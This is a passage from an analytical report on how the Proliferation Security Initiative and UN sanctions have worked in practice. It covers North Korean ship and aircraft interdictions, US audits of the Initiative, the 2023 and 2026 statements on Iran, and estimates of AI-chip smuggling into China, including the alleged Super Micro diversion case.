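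Resolution 2375 also states that its inspection rules apply only to North Korea and do not create customary law. Some members evidently worried that an exception for one country would weaken the rights of flag states everywhere. China, which had insisted on removing the word "interdict" from Resolution 1540, could have vetoed stronger rules. Even the United States had good reason for caution, because a forced boarding could also have led to fighting with a nuclear-armed state.

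### The Kang Nam 1

The first test of Resolution 1874 came within a week of its adoption. On 17 June 2009 the Kang Nam 1, a North Korean-owned and North Korean-flagged freighter, left a North Korean port, apparently for Myanmar. American intelligence officials said the ship had carried North Korean weapons before. It had visited Myanmar in May 2007, and the United States suspected that it was now taking conventional arms there. Myanmar's government denied knowing where the ship was going.

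The US Navy followed the freighter with the destroyer John S. McCain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. is tailing N. Korean cargo ship* (2009) quotes a military official who said that the destroyer had no orders to intercept the freighter and had not asked for any. Senator John McCain, whose father and grandfather the destroyer was named after, wanted the navy to board without permission if there was hard evidence of banned cargo. But Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the resolution "does not include an option for an opposed boarding", according to The Washington Times (2009). If a suspect ship refused to be boarded, he said, the United States would report it to the UN.

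American diplomacy focused on ports along the ship's route. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association's magazine that June that Washington would rely mainly on governments in the region to carry out inspections. This approach fit the Kang Nam's voyage because officials expected the ship to refuel in Singapore, VOA reported. The new resolution restricted fuel sales to the ship in port if the authorities had good reason to suspect its cargo.

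On 30 June American officials said the ship had turned round and was about 250 miles south of Hong Kong, heading north, according to DVB's *North Korean ship makes U-turn* (2009). The UN Panel of Experts explains that countries in South-East Asia had refused to let it into their ports. This is a more convincing reason than fear of the destroyer, which had been nearby for most of the voyage and was publicly known to be limited in what it could do. The navy's role was to ensure that the authorities at every port on the route knew where the ship was and that Washington was watching it.

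Nobody searched the Kang Nam, so its cargo is still unknown. If it was carrying weapons, the operation prevented one delivery by one route, and North Korea kept the goods and could try again. The Nautilus Institute's *Too Much Importance Attached to ‘Ship of Fools’* argues that the ship's return let Washington declare victory without either exposing the gaps in its interdiction policy or risking an escalation at sea. Washington would have had to choose between those two outcomes if it had faced a freighter with enough fuel to reach Myanmar.

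### The MV Light

The MV Light had a North Korean owner and crew but was registered in Belize, which had signed a boarding agreement in 2005. The US destroyer McCampbell intercepted the ship on 26 May 2011, and Belize consented to a search, giving the United States the permission it had lacked with the Kang Nam. RSIS (2011), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that the destroyer's crew asked to board four times and the Light's crew refused each time. After several days the Light turned for home.

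The sources disagree about where the destroyer intercepted the Light. RSIS puts the interception south of Shanghai. Crail, in *U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship*, puts it in the South China Sea and writes that the Light turned back just before the Strait of Malacca. The destroyer may have stopped the ship off China and then followed it south.

The master could not overrule Belize, the flag state, so its consent still stood after he refused. The Americans therefore had a much stronger legal position than the Spaniards had with the So San, but they did not board the ship by force as the Spaniards had. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, told VOA that this was because they were not certain what was on board (*US Stops North Korean Ship on Suspected Burma Mission*).

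Officials had reason to suspect the Light, which had taken weapons to Myanmar and the Middle East before, according to Samore. The New York Times reported that they suspected short-range missiles, while Samore spoke more vaguely of small arms or missile technology. North Korea was not allowed to export any of these, but it said the ship was carrying industrial chemicals to Bangladesh, which could have been legal. If American sailors had boarded by force and found chemicals, the United States would have faced a claim for compensation, and the next flag state might have been slower to agree to a boarding.

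A State Department spokesman said that the ship's refusal to be searched and its retreat confirmed the suspicions. Both actions are evidence, since an honest carrier would have had little reason to abandon a delivery when a search could have cleared the ship. But a North Korean captain might have had orders never to let Americans aboard, whatever the cargo was.

As with the Kang Nam, the coastal states on the ship's route probably mattered more than the warship. The United States had alerted Singapore and Malaysia, and Samore thought North Korea might have worried that one of them would act as the ship passed through the strait. Belize had consented to a boarding under the boarding agreement, but if the crew refuses, such consent is of limited use unless the boarding state is sure enough of its intelligence to use force.

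### Other people's ships

North Korea had already begun to rely less on its own vessels. According to Crail, an unpublished UN Panel report found that the country rarely used them to deliver illicit goods, except on routes short enough to avoid ports where someone might inspect the cargo. Few North Korean cargo ships used foreign flags, and the Panel inferred that the country regarded its own flag as "the best available protection against boarding on the high seas".

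For longer journeys it booked space on foreign container ships. Exporters sealed and mislabelled crates in North Korea, and freight forwarders in other countries repacked them among ordinary goods, usually without knowing what was inside. The documents changed again as the containers passed through East Asian transshipment ports. The Panel's 2010 report describes three cases in which this failed:

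| Reported by | Ship and flag | Declared cargo | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, August 2009 | ANL Australia, Bahamas | Spare parts for an oil boring machine | Military goods on the way to Iran |
| South Korea, October 2009 | MSC Rachele, Panama | Protective work clothing | Clothing usable against chemical weapons, on the way to Syria |
| South Africa, by February 2010 | Westerhever, Liberia | Bulldozer spare parts | Tank parts among sacks of rice, on the way to the Republic of Congo |

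Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas had all signed boarding agreements, but the inspectors did not need the agreements because they searched the ships in port. They also met no resistance from North Korean crews, since the goods were on commercial ships whose owners had schedules to keep.

These three cases and one involving an aircraft at Bangkok were the only arms export violations that states had reported to the sanctions committee since Resolution 1874. The Panel could not tell how many shipments had got through. It cited estimates that North Korea sold $100 million or more of arms and missiles a year. By the spring of 2010, no government had reported stopping any nuclear or missile goods under the resolutions. The Panel thought governments might have made no such interdictions, or might have kept them secret.

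### Why aircraft are different

A navy can follow a ship for two weeks while waiting for permission to board, but nobody can board an aircraft in flight, and a flight is over in hours. Control of air shipments therefore depends on the countries along the route, which have strong powers under international air law. Under the Chicago Convention, a state may search a foreign civil aircraft when it lands or departs, and no aircraft may carry munitions of war over a country without that country's permission. A country that receives a suspicious overflight request can refuse it or require the plane to land for inspection.

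Refusing a plane permission to fly over a country takes little preparation, but it leaves the cargo unexamined and the pilot free to look for another route. If the plane lands, customs officers can get access to everything on board. Resolution 1874 has no procedure for a plane that flies directly to its destination, a gap the Panel of Experts calls an important vulnerability. Some modern cargo planes could fly non-stop from North Korea to Iran if neighbouring countries let them through, though most would have to refuel.

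### The flight that India turned back

On 7 August 2008 an Ilyushin-62 operated by Air Koryo, the North Korean state airline, stopped in Mandalay, Myanmar, on its way to Iran. Controllers in Kolkata had given it permission to cross India. At 06:35 GMT India's civil aviation authority in New Delhi told the Kolkata controllers to cancel the permission. They passed the message to Yangon, where controllers turned the plane back. These details come from a Kolkata supervisor who checked the flight records for the Wall Street Journal, whose article appears in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2008).

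India could close its airspace to the plane without anyone's consent. India was outside the Initiative and had questioned its legality, but officials told the Washington Post that it had agreed to an American request, Oneindia (2008) reported. The officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal still called the refusal part of the Initiative. Neither government would comment at the time. The following year, the American congressman Ed Royce said at a public hearing that India had blocked the plane at American request.

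Royce called the cargo illicit, and unnamed officials suspected items such as missile parts, but nobody has publicly identified it. Leaked American cables show that intelligence on such flights could be uncertain. In April 2008 the U.S. State Department (2008) warned Central Asian governments about flight JS621, an Air Koryo Ilyushin-62 to Iran and Syria that North Korea kept rescheduling. On 23 July the U.S. State Department's *Flight of Proliferation Concern Between DPRK and Iran* (2008) asked governments to deny passage to a flight with the same number or make it land for inspection. This time the department was concerned about passengers, North Koreans who might be working on Iran's missiles. The plane was due to cross China, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan.

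A day later the department sent a correction after noticing that Iran was about to host a meeting of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, on the same dates. The U.S. State Department's *Additional Information on DPRK-Iran Flight* (2008) calls the flight's purpose "unclear" and assures governments that Washington did not want to block diplomats. It adds that Kazakhstan had apparently refused passage before the Americans asked.

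Two weeks later a plane of the same type, flight 621, tried to reach Iran by the southern route. North Korea may have chosen that route because the one through countries to the north had become difficult, but the cables do not establish this, and the August flight may have had a different purpose from the July one. Myanmar could have searched the plane on the ground at Mandalay, but was unlikely to do so because it was suspected of buying North Korean weapons itself.

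In June 2007, before India stopped a flight in this way, a government that American officials did not name refused passage to a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back. The United States suspected a missile-related cargo, and the flight never took place, according to Boese, in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. The contents of that cargo are also unknown.

### The seizure at Bangkok

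The Bangkok case is the best-documented North Korean case because the plane landed. An Ilyushin-76 from Pyongyang stopped to refuel at Don Mueang airport on 11 December 2009, and Thai authorities searched it and found about 35 tons of weapons. The Panel of Experts dates the interdiction to that day, while *Mapping the Labyrinth* (Danssaert, Finardi and Johnson-Thomas, 2010) dates the seizure and the crew's arrest to 12 December. The search may have begun on the evening of the 11th.

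The shipping document, called an air waybill, listed 145 crates of "mechanical parts". The crates held 240 mm rockets and a launcher, rocket-propelled grenades, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and nearly 500 thermobaric rounds, which produce a powerful blast and intense heat. The cargo was reportedly worth $18 million.

The Thais acted on American intelligence and worked with Ukraine's security service, according to Danssaert and colleagues. Thailand had jurisdiction over the plane because it was on Thai soil. Resolution 1874 gave Thailand grounds to hold the cargo and required it to seize the weapons once inspectors had found them. The UN embargo on Iran did not cover weapons of this type, but North Korea was not allowed to export them to anyone.

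It was much harder to find out who had arranged the flight. The plane was registered in Georgia, and its owner was in the United Arab Emirates. A Georgian airline operated it and leased it with a crew to SP Trading, a shell company in New Zealand, which chartered it to Union Top Management, a shell company in Hong Kong. Danssaert and colleagues traced the Hong Kong company to a director supposedly living in Barcelona, but the Spanish authorities told them that no such person existed. The company's representatives vanished on the day of the seizure. In 2013 the Panel accused three people of helping to organize the flight. *Ambushed in Bangkok* (2013) disputed the evidence against them. It was published by IPIS, the Belgian research institute that had published the earlier investigation.

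The destination is also uncertain. The waybill named the Top Energy Institute in Iran as the recipient, but an earlier waybill named a "National Iranian Oil Industry". The flight plan took the plane to Ukraine and then to Tehran. Both countries denied any involvement, and the Panel thought the numerous flight plans might have been hiding the real destination.

North Korea could avoid this kind of exposure by sending smaller items on regular passenger flights. The UN *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2011) describes suspicions that missile-related goods had travelled between North Korea and Iran on scheduled Air Koryo and Iran Air flights, with a transfer in a neighbouring country, the only country that could have inspected them on the way.

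### Sanctions patrols in 2026

The patrols off North Korea now look mainly for fuel going in and bulk commodities coming out. The UN Security Council restricted North Korea's oil imports in 2017, first in Resolution 2375 and again that December in Resolution 2397. Resolution 2375 also prohibits ship-to-ship transfers, in which one vessel moves cargo to another at sea, if either vessel flies the North Korean flag.

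New Zealand has sent patrols to monitor evasion of UN sanctions on North Korea since 2018. In September 2026 the frigate Te Mana and the supply ship Aotearoa, each with a helicopter, finished the latest patrol in the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* reports that the frigate covered about 180,000 square nautical miles, an area larger than mainland France. It monitored seven suspect vessels and broadcast 60 radio warnings. Its job was to report suspected violations, and the navy did not announce any boardings.

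A radio warning can deter a tanker owner who has a reputation to protect or insurance to lose, and a photograph can help a government prosecute a company or blacklist a ship. Both take effect slowly, and governments now have fewer places to send their reports, because Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts in March 2024 and the panel's mandate ended that April.

Crews make their ships hard to identify. They switch off the automatic signal that gives a vessel's name and position, or transmit a false one. They remove flags and paint over names. They alter how low the ship sits in the water, so that a loaded tanker looks empty. If a patrol does not know which state registered a ship, it cannot tell whom to ask for consent to board. It may board a ship that appears stateless, but if the crew resists, it faces the same problem that the Light's crew presented.

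Transfers at sea also remove the advantage that worked against the Kang Nam. A tanker can load fuel legally in one country, transfer it to a North Korean vessel in international waters and return, so the banned transfer never takes place in a foreign port. The North Korean vessel then goes straight home, so North Korea, which is buying the fuel, is the only port state that could inspect it.

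## What the Initiative has achieved, from the first claims to Iran in 2026

The North Korean cases are public mainly because UN experts wrote reports, diplomatic cables leaked or officials talked to journalists. The Initiative has never published a list of the shipments its members have stopped, so anyone assessing its record has to rely on officials' statements, three American audits and, since 2023, a series of joint promises about Iran.

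### Eleven successes in nine months

Within months of the launch in 2003, American officials were claiming successes that they said they could not describe without damaging operations and intelligence sources. On 31 May 2005, Condoleezza Rice said that the United States and ten partners had "quietly cooperated on 11 successful efforts" in the previous nine months, Boese reported. Some had involved arms-related shipments to Iran, but she would not give details. At the same event, Denmark's ambassador to Washington, Ulrik Federspiel, said that missile shipments had fallen significantly since the Initiative began.

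Eleven efforts in nine months is about 15 a year, but they were not necessarily all as significant as the BBC China seizure. An "effort" could be a seized container, a refused overflight or a phone call that persuaded an exporter to cancel a sale. Without knowing the cargoes, nobody outside the governments can tell whether the goods were meant for weapons, or whether the partner would have stopped them anyway.

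Rice also gave no figure for failures. In April 2005, during the nine months she was describing, Germany authorized the export of a high-tech crane that Iran could have used in its missile programme, and the crane left aboard the Hual Africa. The eleven successes could have been most of the trade or very little of it.

Federspiel's claim is no easier to check, because the trade he described is secret. Missile shipments may well have fallen. But by 2005 Libya had renounced its weapons programmes and American troops had overthrown Iraq's government, so the market had lost two likely customers for reasons that had little to do with searching ships.

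The governments had good reasons for secrecy. A published case can expose an informer, as the CIA feared when it moved against Khan's network, or embarrass a government that would rather not be seen helping Washington. Neither reason would prevent an auditor with a security clearance from examining the cases in private.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the American side of the Initiative three times. The first report, from September 2006, is classified, but the second, *Nonproliferation* (2008), summarizes it. The third, *Proliferation Security Initiative*, came out in 2012. The two public reports cover how agencies managed the work and do not assess individual interdictions.

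| Audit | What was missing | How the agencies replied |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Policies and procedures, measures of results, a strategy for resolving interdiction problems with partners | Rejected the recommendations |
| November 2008 | A presidential directive, a budget report, measures of results, written policies at several agencies | Accepted the recommendations |
| March 2012 | Measures of results, full figures for spending | Defense partly accepted both recommendations; State partly accepted the one on spending and rejected the one on measuring results |

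Congress sided with the auditors between the first two audits. An August 2007 law called on the president to issue a directive organizing the agencies' work and required reports on spending. The White House replied that it already had an eight-page directive on interdiction from 2002. GAO pointed out that this directive predated the Initiative and did not cover its meetings, exercises or outreach to other countries. The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI* described a dispute between Congress and the agencies over how to run the Initiative.

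The 2008 audit describes a very small operation. The Defense Department had set aside $800,000 a year to help its regional commands add interdiction scenarios to exercises they were already planning. The FBI had one person working on the Initiative part-time. The customs service had cut its travel budget for meetings and exercises from about $100,000 to about $50,000 in a year.

The activities also centered on a small group of members. Twenty leading countries attended the planning meetings, to which the more than 70 other members were not invited. These other members hosted or co-hosted only six of the 36 exercises in the first five years. When the FBI ran a workshop in 2006 on recognizing weapons-related goods, it invited only the leading countries, although they probably needed the training least.

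By 2012 the agencies had written joint guidance and begun to open more events to other members. At an Australian exercise in September 2010, eight of the 17 delegations came from countries that did not normally attend the planning meetings. But the agencies still had no consistent way to tell whether this work was effective. The State Department aimed for 100 endorsing states in the 2009 fiscal year, missed the target and set none for the next two years. The FBI aimed to take part in at least one exercise a year, a goal that does not measure results, according to the 2012 audit.

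Officials told the auditors that they did not count interdictions because the Initiative builds the capacity to interdict, and governments do not carry out actual interdictions as part of it. They also said they could not credit it with successful interdictions because so many other programmes had the same aim. In 2005 Stephen Rademaker had said that any successful operation by the participants was a success for the Initiative. The 2012 position is more careful, but under it the Initiative deserves at most indirect credit for Rice's 11 efforts and the BBC China seizure.

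The officials also argued that the number of interdictions is misleading. A rise could mean that governments have become better at catching smugglers, or that there is more smuggling. GAO accepted that measurement was difficult and proposed following each activity through to its effects. If the United States paid for a course on gaps in other countries' laws, for example, officials could record how many people attended, what they learned and whether their governments later changed the law. The State Department rejected the recommendation, although it said it supported this kind of analysis. Its refusal is hard to justify on grounds of secrecy, because a record of training courses and new laws need not reveal anything about intelligence.

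### Members and absentees

Membership is the easiest result to measure. The Initiative had 11 members at its launch, about 60 by mid-2005, 93 by 2008 and 98 by early 2012. It reached 105 by May 2018, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative (2018) website. AIDN, an Australian defence industry association, gives a more recent figure of 116, about three-fifths of the world's states. Members include Russia, Libya (the buyer in the BBC China case) and Yemen (the buyer in the So San case).

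American officials told GAO that South Korea endorsed the Initiative in May 2009 because of its experience in the Initiative's activities. North Korea's nuclear test that month was probably a stronger reason. South Korea hosted an exercise and joined the leading group in 2010, so its endorsement led to practical work. For many other members, there is no public evidence of any action beyond endorsement.

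China, India and Indonesia still have not joined the Initiative. China disputes its legality, Indian critics see it as selective and directed against Iran, and Indonesia objects that a few countries set it up without a multilateral process. China's absence probably matters most because China has many ports and borders North Korea and Central Asia. Members can search cargo leaving China only if it later passes through somewhere else.

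The main transshipment centres are better covered. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Khan's network had used, have endorsed the Initiative's principles, and the Emirates ran an exercise with the United States in 2013. But these governments earn money by moving cargo quickly, so they have reason to want specific information before delaying a shipment.

### New laws, practice and higher costs

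The Initiative's defenders prefer to judge it by its effect on governments and smugglers. Rademaker told Boese that life had become "much more complicated" for people trying to move weapons. John Wolf had denied that the BBC China operation belonged to the Initiative, but he said the Initiative made proliferation harder and narrowed the routes.

New national laws would be the most durable gain, because customs officers can use them after the diplomats have moved on. Members have produced model legislation, guides to identifying suspect goods and advice on making decisions quickly. But Resolution 1540 has required every state to control exports and transshipment since 2004, so a new law in a member country could be due to the Security Council, the Initiative or pressure from Washington. Comparing how quickly members and non-members passed such laws would help show the Initiative's effect,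 though governments that already wanted to act were probably more likely to join.

The case that the Initiative has given officials practice in cooperating is stronger. Officials who have met at an exercise know whom to call, and have had to work out which agency can hold a cargo and what happens to it afterwards. In February 2008 the Defense Department ran a simulation based on the boarding agreement with Malta, a useful test of a procedure that allows only hours for a decision. American officials can point to dozens of such events.

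It is less clear that the members practised the right things. Agency officials told GAO that an exercise in New Zealand in September 2008, five years after the Initiative began, was the first live one to focus mostly on law enforcement. In most real cases, customs officers and prosecutors deal with containers in port, so the early exercises with warships prepared members for the less common kind of interdiction.

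Smuggling has become more expensive in at least one case, because North Korea had to start paying for space on foreign ships for long voyages. UN sanctions and American intelligence also contributed to this change, so the Initiative was responsible for only part of the effect. Using foreign ships also made the shipments harder to recognize, and some presumably got through.

The Initiative is so cheap that even a modest benefit could justify it. The Defense Department reported total spending of about $519,000 in the 2011 annual report to Congress. The actual cost is higher, since military commands generally recorded only their travel and most other agencies reported nothing, but it is still far less than that of almost any other way of stopping a weapons programme. On the public evidence, the Initiative has probably made it more normal for one government to ask another to search a cargo, but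 nobody has shown how many more weapons shipments it has stopped as a result.

### Iran and the statement of 2023

Iran has become the main test of whether the members will use these habits against a particular country. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231, which kept restrictions on Iran's missile programme until 18 October 2023.

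On that day, 47 endorsing states promised to keep stopping missile-related shipments to and from Iran, in the *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023). The Statement of Interdiction Principles names no country, but the joint statement applies its four commitments to Iran's missiles and drones.

The 47 states were using a voluntary promise to replace part of an expiring UN restriction. They could keep their own export controls and sanctions and continue to exchange intelligence. But their promise could not make a shipment illegal in a country that had no law against it. A port state outside the group was free to treat missile parts for Iran as an ordinary purchase by a sovereign government, much as Yemen had treated its Scuds.

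The list of signatories shows where the promise was weak. All 11 founders and most of Europe signed, but Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Bahrain was the only Gulf monarchy to sign. Of the seven countries that share a land border with Iran, all but Pakistan have endorsed the Initiative, but none of those six signed. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the three largest ship registries, did not sign either, though Panama did.

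Fewer than half of the endorsing states were willing to sign a public statement naming Iran, and most of the countries best placed to stop its shipments did not sign. A government that refuses to sign can still help in private, as India did in 2008 without being a member, and Iran's neighbours had obvious reasons to avoid provoking it.

### The return of UN sanctions

Two years later the missile restrictions came back, along with the older nuclear and arms sanctions. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom accused Iran of breaking the 2015 agreement and triggered snapback, a procedure in Resolution 2231 that automatically restores the old sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes as permanent members to stop it. On 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted,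 according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

Six Security Council resolutions on Iran, adopted between 2006 and 2010, came back into force at midnight GMT on 27–28 September 2025. Global Affairs Canada's *G7 Foreign Ministers Statement on Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025) welcomed their return. The resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium, bar it from importing or exporting arms, and authorize states to seize prohibited cargo. A willing port state could again rely on a Security Council decision, which it had not been able to do since 2023. But Resolution 1929, the most extensive of the six, still requires the flag state's consent for an inspection on the high seas, as the resolutions on North Korea do.

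Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions returned. Iran says that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions ended on 18 October 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025). Russia and China made the same argument in the summer of 2026, when they tried to stop the Security Council from discussing the subject. They lost the vote by 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to *Non-proliferation*, the United Nations' transcript of the meeting. Britain and France replied that the Council had followed the procedure it set in 2015, and that the outcome bound every member state.

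The European argument seems stronger, since snapback was meant to let sanctions return over the objection of a permanent member. But a country that agrees with Russia and China can still let a shipment through and say that no valid resolution prohibits it. Russia's position is especially awkward for the Initiative because Russia has endorsed its principles. Those principles let each member judge which shipments are of concern, so Russia can reject the sanctions without formally breaking its commitment.

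In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss how to apply the restored resolutions. Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026) reproduces the American statement, which describes the meeting as an opportunity to secure commitments from several countries that intended to receive American technical help. This resembles the Initiative's own work, but the statement does not mention the Initiative. Washington evidently could bring 40 governments together without it, which makes the Initiative's separate contribution harder to identify.

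### The statement of October 2026

The Initiative's members issued another statement on Iran on 2 October 2026, a few days after the first anniversary of snapback. Fifty-six states joined it, according to *56 دولة تتعهد بحرمان إيران من امتلاك مواد لبرنامجيها النووي والصاروخي* (2026), a report on the Egyptian news site Vetogate, so at least nine of them had not signed the 2023 statement. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that Lithuania took part to support efforts to strengthen the non-proliferation system.

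The new statement goes well beyond missiles and drones. The signatories promised to

- prevent the supply of goods and technology that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its means of delivering nuclear weapons;
- apply the restored limits on arms shipments to and from Iran;
- stop direct and indirect transfers of such goods from or through their territory;
- exchange information quickly about Iranian proliferation;
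- review their national laws where necessary;
- take steps to support interdictions.

The promise about indirect transfers is the most useful, because it covers goods that pass through one country on the way to another. Its effect depends on whether the Gulf ports and the Asian transshipment centres apply it. A promise by Lithuania or Slovakia to stop transshipment to Iran is welcome, but much less of Iran's trade is likely to pass through either country than through Dubai.

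The promise to share information could matter more than the number of signatures, since the BBC China operation depended on advance information. The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran* reports that the members promised streamlined procedures for passing on such information. The Statement of Interdiction Principles contained the same promise 23 years earlier. To show progress, the members would need to report how long a warning takes to reach a port and how often port authorities act on it.

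It will also be harder than it was in Libya to find out what got through. Libya told the inspectors about the container the authorities had missed. In Iran, the IAEA can no longer account for the stock of centrifuges, rotors and several other items, as a UN official, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council in the summer of 2026. She said the agency did not think it could recover this knowledge. If another shipment of rotors reaches Iran, the inspectors may have no earlier count to show that the stock has grown.

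### Interdiction and blockade

The members issued their statement while the United States was at war with Iran. American and Israeli attacks had begun on 28 February 2026, and by April the American navy was carrying out blockade operations around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June to end the fighting, but clashes resumed within weeks. At the end of September, President Donald Trump was still talking about winning the war.

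A blockade and an interdiction under the Initiative can look the same to a freighter's crew, but their legal bases differ. A blockade is an act of war. Under the customary law of armed conflict, a state at war may close an enemy's coast to ships of every nation if it announces the blockade and has the forces to enforce it. Its warships may then capture ships that try to get through, whatever flag they fly. Whether the state was entitled to go to war is a separate question.

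Suppose a ship registered in Panama is carrying missile parts to an Iranian port. Outside a war, the United States would have to ask Panama for permission to board, or ask a government along the route to search the ship in port. If the ship were registered in Iran, only Iran could consent to a boarding at sea. An American warship enforcing a lawful blockade would need no permission in either case. It could also turn back ships carrying ordinary goods such as furniture, which the Initiative does not cover.

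Captures by the blockading navy therefore do not belong in the Initiative's record, even if the intelligence came from a member. The overlap will also make the 2026 record hard to interpret. If fewer missile parts reached Iran that year, the reason could have been the blockade, the bombing, the restored sanctions or better cooperation between customs services.

The war may also make some members more cautious. A government that searches a container under UN sanctions is enforcing a Security Council decision, but Iran may see the search as helping its enemy. The Jerusalem Post reports that the October statement also supported Operation Economic Outcast, an American sanctions campaign. That support makes it harder for members to present their cooperation as separate from American policy.

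Some American allies deliberately planned a separate naval mission to protect shipping in the strait. Their *Joint statement on the multinational military mission for the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) says that the mission will begin only in a "permissive environment" and will be "distinct from any other military campaign".

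## How AI chips reach forbidden buyers, and what has stopped them

The Initiative covers weapons of mass destruction and missiles, so its members have made no commitments about AI chips. The Security Council has not restricted chip sales to China either, and China could veto any attempt to do so. The rules are mostly American export controls, which the United States enforces with some help from the countries the chips pass through. Smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China by the end of 2025, according to the best available estimates. Governments have publicly described very few cases of chips being stopped in transit.

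### What the American rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Buyers usually get them in servers of eight, and the rules cover the servers too.

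The controls also apply after the first sale. A company in Thailand that buys such a server needs an American licence to send it on to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the American government's phrase for this principle, "the law follows the goods". Sending the server on without a licence is called diversion, and the largest alleged smuggling cases involve diversion.

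The US rules on chip exports keep changing. In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. BIS lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. Since December 2025 the United States has allowed some sales to China of the more powerful H200. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 H200s had entered China by November 2026. A customs officer in a third country therefore cannot tell from the chip alone whether a shipment to China is illegal, and would also need to know whether BIS had issued a licence for it.

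### How many chips get through

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its 2025 paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. They write that the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

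Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies, buy in bulk from server makers, and send on part of what they buy. For each route, they chose plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of companies and the size of their orders, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

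The evidence for these ranges is thin. Much of it comes from six news outlets whose reporters talked to sellers in China, who have reason to exaggerate how much they can supply. The authors also found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, but the authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI reports the model's 90 per cent range as 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Because the top of that range is 40 times the bottom, the median is better read as a rough estimate than as a count.

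In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate of the number of physical chips is lower, at 466,000, because newer chips count for more than one H100. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. For 2024 alone it estimates 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS figure.

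Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted doubtful allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seems to sell, which gave 700,000.

The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems. The second method's figures for sellers and sales come largely from CNAS, so it is not an independent check on the earlier estimate. The first method relies on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a figure Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion. It also depends heavily on two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions.

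Public trade records show only a tiny part of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched customs data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The same study found that Chinese universities and research institutes paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips.

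### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies it as Super Micro. No court has tested the allegations.

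According to the indictment, the men got a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States, and the manufacturer shipped them to Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They don't give the number of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips.

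The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how investigators discovered the scheme, and it mentions no seizure of servers on their way to China. Checks on the buyer came too late and at first did not work. When the manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the defendants allegedly displayed thousands of dummy servers, some of which they later used for a Commerce Department inspection. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on further shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public.

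A supplier might have had doubts earlier if it had made a simpler check and asked where the buyer planned to run the servers. Grunewald points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The reported buyer was a little-known firm in Bangkok, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

### Shipments and orders that somebody stopped

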